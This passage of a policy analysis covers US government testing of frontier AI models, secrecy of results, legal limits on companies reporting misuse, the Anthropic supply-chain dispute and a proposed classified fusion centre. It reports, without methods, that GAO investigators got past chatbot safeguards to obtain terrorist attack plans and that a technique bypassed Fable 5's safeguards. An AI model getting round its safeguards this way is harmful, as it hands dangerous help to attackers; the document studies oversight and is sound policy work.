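In early June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in a story still available in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources also said that CAISI was still testing models internally, and that the White House had told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements.

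Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI warns American companies away from unsafe products by reporting flaws in Chinese models. His letter cites the Journal's story as its source for the halt, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

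CAISI may have stopped publishing only some of its work. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on 16 June, after the reported order to stop. In October, CAISI also published voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling accidents during AI testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But in November, the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its safety research. Officials may have been mainly holding back findings about American models, which would explain all of this, but they haven't said so.

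The administration has given few reasons in public. When the Journal asked about CAISI, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting the American people. An official said of the framework that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. With that remark, the official conceded that at least some of the framework isn't secret but didn't explain what harm publishing it would do.

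There are better arguments for withholding some results. Criminals could learn which model to use from a report that one is much better than its rivals at hacking power stations. If officials published only the harmless results, readers could guess what the missing ones contained. These arguments apply to detailed findings about a particular model, but not to the rules on who may use a submitted model, how a company asks for a review or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. Publishing those rules would let outsiders judge whether the government follows them.

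Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for information about the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

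### Who controls CAISI

CAISI has lost much of its independence from the White House. In April its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had to resign within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

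The move might help with secret testing, since officials close to the president can more easily persuade the NSA to tell a developer what went wrong. But the move also makes CAISI's findings easier to suppress or soften for political reasons, as critics told the Associated Press. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight under civilian leadership, wants the work done in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

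The arrangement may change again. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up on 4 October has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its proposals are therefore due at the start of February 2027.

### Outside checks

Some government testing is still public. In November 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Federal investigators got past the safeguards and produced detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Developers can answer a public finding like this, and Congress can ask them what they have changed. Public tests work well for showing that a safeguard fails, but secret knowledge becomes important when testers need to judge whether a model's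 answer would have helped a capable attacker, which is harder.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a check inside the secret system. It objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would serve as assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

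A second cleared team would be an improvement, because it could find a wrong answer in the benchmark or notice that a model had missed the threshold by one question. The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, since the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres. They would also need time, and the whole review has to fit into 30 days. They could save time by checking the benchmark before any model arrives, which would leave only the grading to review.

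## What companies give in return, and the law and pressure around it

A government test can show what a model is able to do, but only the developer sees what millions of customers are doing with it. Return reporting is the information that companies give the government about misuse and capabilities seen in their models. It covers three subjects:

- suspicious actors, such as a group of accounts that seems to belong to a foreign intelligence service;
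- dangerous requests, meaning what such users asked and what the model answered;
- model capabilities, including ones that the company's own testers found before any customer did.

Hersman would have companies report on all three, but leave out proprietary information and logs that identify users. This would protect privacy but remove the detail an agency may need most. If a developer reports that an unnamed customer has spent three weeks asking about equipment for a chemical plant, an agency that knows the name of a foreign programme's buyer can't tell whether he is that customer. The developer could withhold the name until the agency gets a court order, which would be slower but would let a judge check the request.

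### What companies report now

Most reporting to the federal government is voluntary. Anthropic chose to warn authorities about the GTG-1002 hackers in 2025, and several developers let CAISI test their models.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, a committee aide said the companies discussed their newest models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also discussed the White House's accusation that China was copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed other committees and the White House the same week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do.

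Both companies confirmed the briefings, which are good evidence that the companies report on capabilities. It isn't public whether they also described suspicious customers, and congressional staff couldn't have checked such customers against intelligence files anyway. A company's description of its own model isn't normally classified, so the classified setting suggests that the discussion touched on government secrets or that the committee was being careful.

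Outsiders have a harder time finding out what companies withhold, since neither companies nor the government publish the reports. Companies have good reason to withhold a detailed account of a successful jailbreak, which would help other people use it. They also have commercial reasons to hold back, because a report on an unreleased model reveals their plans. Developers can't see some misuse themselves. The models that Anthropic supplies to national security agencies record a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

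Congress has required some reporting, but only of cyber incidents. Under a 2022 law, certain operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was still under White House review in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. The rule won't require an AI developer to report a customer who asks about nerve agents.

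### How far the law protects a report

A company that wants to voluntarily report more has to consider several laws, most of which treat reports about hacking more favorably than reports about weapons.

| Rule | Reports about hacking | Reports about CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protects them until 11 December 2026 | Does not cover them |
| 2014 antitrust statement | Reassures companies that exchange threat information | Does not cover them, though its reasoning may apply |
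| Export controls | Exempt software flaws and responses to attacks from some controls | Restrict what foreigners may receive |
| Stored Communications Act | Gives way to the 2015 Act for threat indicators | Allows disclosure of messages only in certain cases, such as emergencies |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The Act set up a voluntary exchange of "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a flaw, and of measures to defend against them. In return, according to Brown (2026) in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the Act exempts the exchange from antitrust law, keeps a company's commercial information confidential, preserves the secrecy of its lawyers' advice, overrides other laws that might forbid the exchange, and protects the company from lawsuits. Hunton's *Congress Extends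 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* adds that the Act limits how regulators may use what companies share.

Before sharing, a company that wants these protections must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, as Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late?* explains. A hacker's network address can stay in the report, but the name of an employee whose password he stole normally has to come out. To be protected from lawsuits over a report to the government, the company must also normally send it through the Department of Homeland Security rather than directly to an agency such as the NSA.

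An indicator under the Act has to concern a threat to a computer system or the information on it. A developer can therefore use the Act to report the address and code of a customer who asks a model for code to break into a hospital's network, but it gets no protection for reporting a customer who asks for help with a nerve agent. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only among the purposes for which agencies may use the cyber information they receive.

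The Act less clearly covers a jailbreak that exposes weapons knowledge. It covers methods of defeating a security control, and a safeguard classifier is arguably such a control. But the classifier protects the public from the model's answers, whereas Congress was thinking of controls that protect a computer from intruders, so a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on the Act here.

### The Act's uncertain future

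The Act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, just before the government shut down. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and renewed it retroactively on 3 February. A stopgap spending law has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) calls Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, a roadblock to a longer renewal because he wants it to address his free-speech concerns. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that, as of early November, the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. The changes to the Act that MeriTalk describes all concern cybersecurity, so a company reporting on biology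 would probably gain nothing from them.

Industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse in the Act would put the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws "fundamentally at risk". The 2025 lapse gives some reason to doubt this, as it seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act, as it did. They would have less reason to expect renewal after a year-long lapse. A lapse would also do more harm to a new programme than to an established one, because potential participants are still deciding whether to join.

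### Antitrust law and export controls

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, so lawyers worry when rival developers pool information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement to reassure companies that wanted to exchange cyber threat information. The agencies reasoned that the technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans, so a well-designed exchange is unlikely to harm competition. Hersman cites the statement as a precedent for AI. She also suggests having a central body combine anonymised data so that companies don't have to pass it to each other.

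The statement covers only cyber threats and doesn't bind the courts. Its reasoning would still apply to a warning that some group is seeking a pathogen, since such a warning has nothing to do with prices either. Reports on capabilities are more sensitive, because a developer that learns what its rival's unreleased model can do may change its own plans. A company can avoid most of this risk by reporting only to the government.

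The antitrust risk grows when companies agree on a response. If five developers hear the same warning and each decides to have its models refuse a dangerous question, they have acted independently. But if they agree to delay their next models by three months, they have jointly restricted supply, and a court might object even though their motive was safety.

Export controls are also looser for information about cyber threats than for information about weapons. US rules on hacking tools exempt disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks from some controls. Weapons information has no equally clear exemption.

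The legal risk depends on who receives the report. Export rules restrict transfers to foreigners, so telling an American official is not usually an export, but a developer may need a licence to share the same finding with the UK's AI Security Institute. If the finding concerns nuclear weapons, it may also be Restricted Data. Hersman proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from penalties when they report in good faith, and thinks Congress may have to create it.

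### Users' messages

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. Its exceptions allow disclosure with a user's consent, to protect the company's own rights or property, and in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

It's unclear how this law applies to AI models. An email company carries messages between other people, but an AI developer's own model receives and answers the user's messages. If a court treats the developer as the recipient of those messages, the developer may disclose them much more freely than a carrier may.

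The emergency exception fits a user who says he will release a nerve agent tomorrow, but it is a poor fit for one who has asked slightly worrying questions for six months, even though an agency might be more interested in the second user. A developer can reduce the legal uncertainty by stating in its terms of service that it may report serious misuse, but few customers will read the terms, and a business customer may refuse to sign them. For hacking, the 2015 Act largely removes the problem because it overrides other laws.

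### When a company searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. If an agency gives a developer a secret list of phrases and network addresses, and the developer searches its users' conversations for them, the developer may be acting as the government's agent. In that case, the law treats the search as the government's own, and the search normally requires a warrant.

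In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) the Supreme Court said that the answer depends on all the circumstances. Three other decisions show which circumstances matter:

- In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol but did not require it. The court still treated the tests as government searches. Officials had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that they wanted it and sought access to the results.
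- In *United States v. Walther* (1981) the federal appeals court that covers California asked whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had reasons of his own. An airline employee who had taken money from drug agents for earlier tips was the government's agent when he opened a suspicious case.
- In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) the same appeals court held that Yahoo and Facebook had acted privately when they searched accounts for evidence of child abuse. They had their own business reasons to keep such users away, even though federal law required them to report what they found.

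These precedents involve luggage, drug tests and online accounts, so applying them to AI models requires some guesswork.

| What the agency does | Whose search it probably is |
|---|---|
| Sends indicators to many companies and asks for nothing back | The company's |
| Gives one company a secret list and says it would welcome the results | Uncertain |
| Asks the company to search for the list and report every match | The government's |
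| Makes a contract depend on the reports | The government's |

A developer can argue that, like Yahoo, it has its own reasons to keep spies and would-be murderers off its service. This argument is strong when the developer understands what it is looking for. It is much weaker in the forgery example, where the engineer searches for questions about curling sheets only because an official told him to. He doesn't know why the phrase matters, so it is hard for him to claim that the search serves his company's purposes. When an agency keeps its reasons secret, a court is therefore more likely to treat the search as the government's.

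Officials may also need a warrant to view what the program flags. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four email attachments, and an official opened them though no Google employee had viewed them. The appeals court that covers California held that he needed a warrant. Some other appeals courts have been more lenient. To be safe, an employee of the developer should read a flagged conversation before any official does, or the agency should get a warrant.

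Courts usually respond to an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from trial. This gives the FBI a reason to limit its involvement in a company's searches, since too much could ruin a prosecution. An intelligence agency that never plans to prosecute has much less reason to do so, and the user may never learn that anyone searched his conversations.

Many of the intended targets would have no Fourth Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad. Americans whom the list flags by mistake have the strongest claims. As the earlier worked example showed, even a good signal flags many harmless conversations.

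### Civil liberties objections

The broadest objection is that the developer has to scan everyone's conversations to find a few suspects. A judge would not let the police open every letter in a city just because some might come from a spy, but a company searching on the government's behalf could do the equivalent without a judge's approval. People might also stop asking a model about medicine or politics if they thought officials would hear about it.

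Secrecy makes this worse because users can't challenge a list they can't see, and the company can't easily notice if an agency expands it. If officials added some phrases used by protesters to a list of phrases about weapons, an engineer who had never understood the original entries might not notice anything wrong.

The civil liberties group EPIC objects to NSPM-11 for related reasons. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes Trump for replacing Biden's memorandum without keeping the detailed framework that had banned some government uses of AI and required extra care with others. It also notes that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. EPIC is writing about the government's own use of AI, but its concerns would also apply to return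 reporting if agencies used AI to search what companies sent them.

Hersman would forbid officials from using companies' reports for law enforcement or to punish the companies, and would keep the body that receives the reports separate from foreign intelligence collection. These limits would answer much of the objection, but the ban on law enforcement use would need an emergency exception so that officials who learned of a planned attack could tell the police. Privacy groups would reasonably want to see the wording of that exception.

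An agency can lower the legal risk by explaining the behaviour that worries it and letting the developer write its own detection rule. The developer's staff would read the matches, ban users who broke its terms and report the pattern without names. If the agency then wanted a name, it would ask a judge. This is slower than sending a list and receiving the matches, and it requires the agency to share its reasons.

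### The supply-chain designation

A company's search also looks more like a government search when the company isn't free to refuse. In 2026 the government gave AI companies several reasons to doubt that they could refuse.

Anthropic had been one of the Pentagon's more trusted suppliers. It held a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

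On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. The supply-chain risk label is for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

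The Pentagon argues that it can't depend in wartime on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product will perform. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but worries about the uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replies that its two limits were contract terms, that it has no technical way to enforce them on government systems, and that officials were punishing it for speaking publicly.

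The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage a product | Anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
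| State in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The California judge found the government's evidence thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with its models after delivery, but later conceded that it had no such access. Their remaining argument was a loss of "trust", which they attributed partly to the company's hostile tone in the press. The judge also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he labelled it a danger. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

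The Washington court based its decision on a broader law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's reasons don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California decision. But they rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, so the two courts took different views of the government's motives. The ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, but not out of work for the rest of the federal government.

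On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling on its supply chain label. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. That prediction rests on only three cases, and full courts deny most such requests.

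The government kept using and discussing Anthropic's models throughout. In spring 2026, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. By August the government was also discussing using Mythos in several sensitive settings. This weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage. A defender of the designation could answer that the NSA can safely study a model in a controlled setting without soldiers having to depend on it.

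### What the designation teaches other companies

Anthropic's own disclosures helped the government's case. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the company's chief executive emailed the Pentagon that the problem was almost solved. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in court. The Washington court also relied on refusals that Anthropic had since dealt with, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

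A developer that follows the case will probably still report a foreign hacker, because it risks little by doing so. It has more reason to hesitate before telling an agency that its own model has behaved badly, but the government most needs such reports when a model is close to being dangerous.

The dispute did not stop Anthropic from reporting; the company gave its classified briefing to House staff less than two months after the designation. But a company fighting being labeled a security risk has a special reason to look cooperative, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a developer with less at stake would behave.

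### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

Most of what is known about the government's evidence comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few simple software flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and Anthropic found that other public models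 could discover them without a bypass.

*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports, from the same statement, that officials described only one limited technique, and only orally. Anthropic also reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. If Anthropic was right, the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users because of an ability that competitors were already selling. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

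Officials may have had better evidence than they showed. For example, they might have known that a foreign intelligence service was using the technique against a particular target. In that case, stopping access for a few weeks would have been easier to reverse than a successful attack. They could not have put such evidence in an unclassified letter, but they could have explained it to cleared employees at Anthropic if the company's facility clearance was still valid. Whether they did so before 30 June is not public.

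Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. She calls the government's conduct "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and writes that trust is "running low". Anthropic was milder and blamed a misunderstanding, but it warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Such orders could greatly reduce reporting even if they are rare. Suppose a developer finds 20 narrow jailbreaks a year and believes each report has a 2% chance of triggering a withdrawal. If it reports them all, it faces a 33% chance of at least one withdrawal (1 − 0.98^20). Its managers might prefer to fix the jailbreaks without reporting them. They would be more willing to report if officials promised to show them the evidence and allow a few days for a repair before ordering a withdrawal, except in an emergency.

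A developer could instead conclude that it should talk to officials more, so that they can tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic's experience is only somewhat encouraging, because the company had worked with the government for weeks before the release and still received the order.

### Section 3(b) of NSPM-11

A week before the withdrawal, Trump had signed NSPM-11. In section 3(b) he told the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontractors.

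One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Mondaq interprets the section as ordering agencies to drop AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". Trump probably had this in mind, since he signed the memorandum about three months after the designation of Anthropic. But the text is narrower than that. A company that refuses one contract term has not obviously shown a repeated pattern, and a limit that exists only in a contract doesn't let the company switch anything off.

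An agency may grant a waiver of up to one year when it needs the company for national security. The White House text lists "threat intelligence sharing" as one possible reason, along with testing and urgent operations. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

The waiver could allow information sharing to continue during a dispute. Without it, an agency that had to end a company's contract might also lose a useful source of reports about foreign hackers. The section doesn't specify which side has to be the one sharing, so an agency could also use the waiver to keep warning a company about threats.

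But the waiver may also put pressure on the company. Suppose a developer has a $200 million contract that survives only because an agency values its reports. The waiver expires after a year, and the agency then decides whether to grant another. The developer would find it hard to refuse if the agency asked it for more reports or to search for a new list of phrases. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump seeks partnerships with "willing" companies, but this developer might agree mainly to keep its contract.

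A court might notice this, because the Supreme Court treated the tests in the railway case as government searches even though officials had not ordered them. The 2015 Act also does not authorize agencies to make a contract depend on a company's reports of cyber threats, so an agency would need another legal basis for such a condition. A user whose conversation led to his arrest could cite the waiver as evidence that the developer had searched the conversation on the government's behalf. The developer could answer this better if it had been making the same kind of reports before its contract was in danger.

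## The case for a permanent classified channel, premise by premise

Hersman proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center two weeks after Anthropic restored the models it had withdrawn in June 2026. The center would replace improvised dealings between companies and agencies, like those in that episode. In intelligence work, "fusion" means combining reports from several sources into one assessment.

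Officials and company staff with security clearances would work in the same secure facilities and use the centre's classified computers. They would exchange threat information daily, work out what a model could do for a particular adversary, run secret tests and send warnings in a crisis. Hersman would start with biological threats, because she expects an emergency there and thinks cyber threats already have better channels. A firewall would keep officials from using the shared information to penalise companies or enforce the law. Companies and the government would govern the centre together.

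Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress put under the Director of National Intelligence in 2004 so that analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies could study the same reports on terrorism. She values its legal rules for handling information about Americans and its power to bring agencies together. But that centre mainly combines what different parts of government know, while hers would also give classified information to employees of rival companies, who would then go back to work on commercial products. The older centre's record is a poor guide to how that would turn out.

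Other organisations have made similar proposals. According to Hersman's summary, *After Mythos* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) calls for the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and *Prepared, not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security) recommends more information sharing with the AI industry. CSET thinks agencies could start sharing under their existing powers, with the Frontier Model Forum as their point of contact, and treats a new sharing centre as the more ambitious option.

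*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) proposes naming one lead agency so that developers know whom to call, then either clearing some of the developers' staff or writing tear lines for them. The first step would be to ask developers what they want to know. The paper is mainly concerned with the theft of models, while Hersman is mainly concerned with misuse. She also argues that existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff for the work, so she wants a new one.

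Her case depends on five premises, and each is more convincing for some threats than for others.

### Premise 1: Agencies know things that would change what developers do

The best evidence for this premise comes from the nuclear field. Anthropic built a safeguard classifier from NNSA's list of warning signs, and few outsiders could have told the company which of its labels were wrong. For hacking, the only public measurement is the Pentagon's 2011 trial, which offers weaker support because only two of 52 detected cases depended on NSA information that the contractors lacked. There is no public measurement for chemical and biological weapons.

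AI companies may also learn of misuse before any agency does. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* that Anthropic found the Iranian government had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. Anthropic also found a Chinese-linked operation that used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies. These customers typed their requests into Anthropic's product, so the company had the evidence on its own servers from the first day.

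But a company that sees a request first may not understand it. A question about ships' positions could come from an insurer, a hobbyist or a missile crew. The Navy may know that someone was following three of its ships that week, so it could recognise which request matters. A company can therefore have the request while an agency has the other information about the case, which is often what explains the request.

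In a related complaint, an industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too much short-lived data, such as hostile addresses, which companies can often find on their own, and too few of the broad assessments that executives need. This was a single interview about protecting models from theft, but it is consistent with the 2011 trial and suggests that a centre that mostly distributed lists of addresses would disappoint its members.

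Officials could test the premise for biology before building anything. Developers could hand over their rules on what their models refuse, and a panel of cleared scientists could count how many it would change. If the panel would change only four of 200 rules, a permanent centre would be hard to justify, but 60 changes would give developers a strong reason to want the explanations. An adversary would learn almost nothing if officials published only the count. The panel could be wrong, as US intelligence agencies were about Iraq's biological weapons.

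### Premise 2: Developers cannot get the information elsewhere

AI companies can often get information about hacking threats from sources other than the government. Security firms sell it, and developers exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum. CSET notes that Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attacks. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of IT staff whose organisations use threat intelligence. In it, 17% named an industry sharing centre as their main source and 15–18% named a government programme, so most relied mainly on other sources.

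Some developers also have a classified channel already. Mitch and colleagues write that Microsoft and Google take part in classified intelligence sharing, though newer companies may lack the secure facilities for it. This sharing presumably helps the two companies defend their networks, but it is not public whether any of the information reaches the people who decide what Google's Gemini models refuse.

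Nuclear weapons are the opposite case, because under the law on Restricted Data a developer has no clearly lawful way to get the information except through a government test or an approved briefing.

Chemical and biological weapons fall in between. The science is mostly public, but part of the record is secret, and a developer can't buy access to it. The developer can hire a retired weapons inspector, who will know which published accounts are misleading but may not be free to say so.

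Developers have asked for more information. Mitch and colleagues quote Anthropic's March 2025 request for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies", and note that the company also wanted faster security clearances. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that Anthropic felt short of information at the time, because cleared staff also help a company sell to the government.

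### Premise 3: Agencies can pass it on without unacceptable leaks

The Pentagon has sent classified warnings to cleared defence contractors for well over a decade, and it would probably have stopped if it had found the leaks intolerable. AI companies are a harder case because so many people want to know what they are doing.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, investigators found the device concealed in toilet paper behind a television. Prosecutors allege that staff used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. No court has ruled on the charges, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, did not say that a foreign state was involved.

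The rules forbid classified briefings in ordinary conference rooms, so such a device would not have recorded a briefing that complied. But it might well have recorded the later meeting where a cleared engineer asked his colleagues to make the model refuse a new kind of request and wouldn't say why.

A secret is much more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each person who knows it has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it, deliberately or carelessly. If 40 company employees know it for five years, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.995^200). With eight employees, it is 18%. This difference is a good argument for Hersman's small core of cleared experts.

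The added risk also depends on how many officials already know the secret. If 12 officials know it for the same five years, the chance of a leak is 26%, and adding eight engineers raises it to 39%. If 2,000 officials know it, one of them will almost certainly leak it, so adding the engineers makes no practical difference. An agency could therefore start by sharing secrets that many officials already know and keep the closely held ones for its own tests.

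Mitch and colleagues describe a way to limit exposure further. Intelligence agencies write a tear line about a threat, such as a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI companies. A lead agency sends it to all the companies, which search their records and report whether they found anything. The lead agency removes the companies' names and passes the results back to the intelligence agencies. Only companies that found signs of the campaign then get more detail.

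This works well for hacking, where a vague warning is enough to start a search. It would also work for a suspicious buyer of laboratory equipment, if developers could search their customers' payment details. It's much less useful for a bottleneck, such as the curling sheets in the forgery example, because even the first warning has to name the subject.

### Premise 4: Both sides will cooperate in good faith

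Companies and agencies have cooperated when they had something to gain. In 2025, for example, government testers reported flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies fixed them. It is harder to know whether a company will report its own failures to a government that may punish it for them. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives companies reason to fear that punishment.

The officials in charge of AI policy have talked a good deal about enforcement. Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced in October 2026. He said Americans want to see the government as "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported. He also called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, wants officials to be able to check companies' safety claims themselves and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force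 Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

The Justice Department has set up a group for the same purpose. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the group, which was announced on 5 November and will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The group includes the FBI and is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force. Part of its job is to act against foreign states and criminals who misuse AI, and companies should welcome that. But if companies gave the Force confidential reports, the Force would hold them while in regular contact with the people who decide whether to prosecute those companies. Hersman's firewall would have to keep the reports from those people.

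Aviation offers some hope that a firewall can work. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't fine them or suspend their licences. The aviation regulator gave NASA the job in 1976 because it expected pilots to withhold reports from a body that could punish them. The regulator also agreed not to use the reports against pilots, except in cases of accidents and crimes. For AI companies, too, who receives the reports matters as much as the promise not to use them for punishment. A centre run by Clayton's Force would start with a disadvantage, however carefully its lawyers wrote the rules.

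The scheme also has limits as a precedent. Thousands of pilots file reports, so nobody can easily guess who made which mistake. With only five or six frontier developers, an official who reads an anonymous report about an unreleased model may know at once which company built it.

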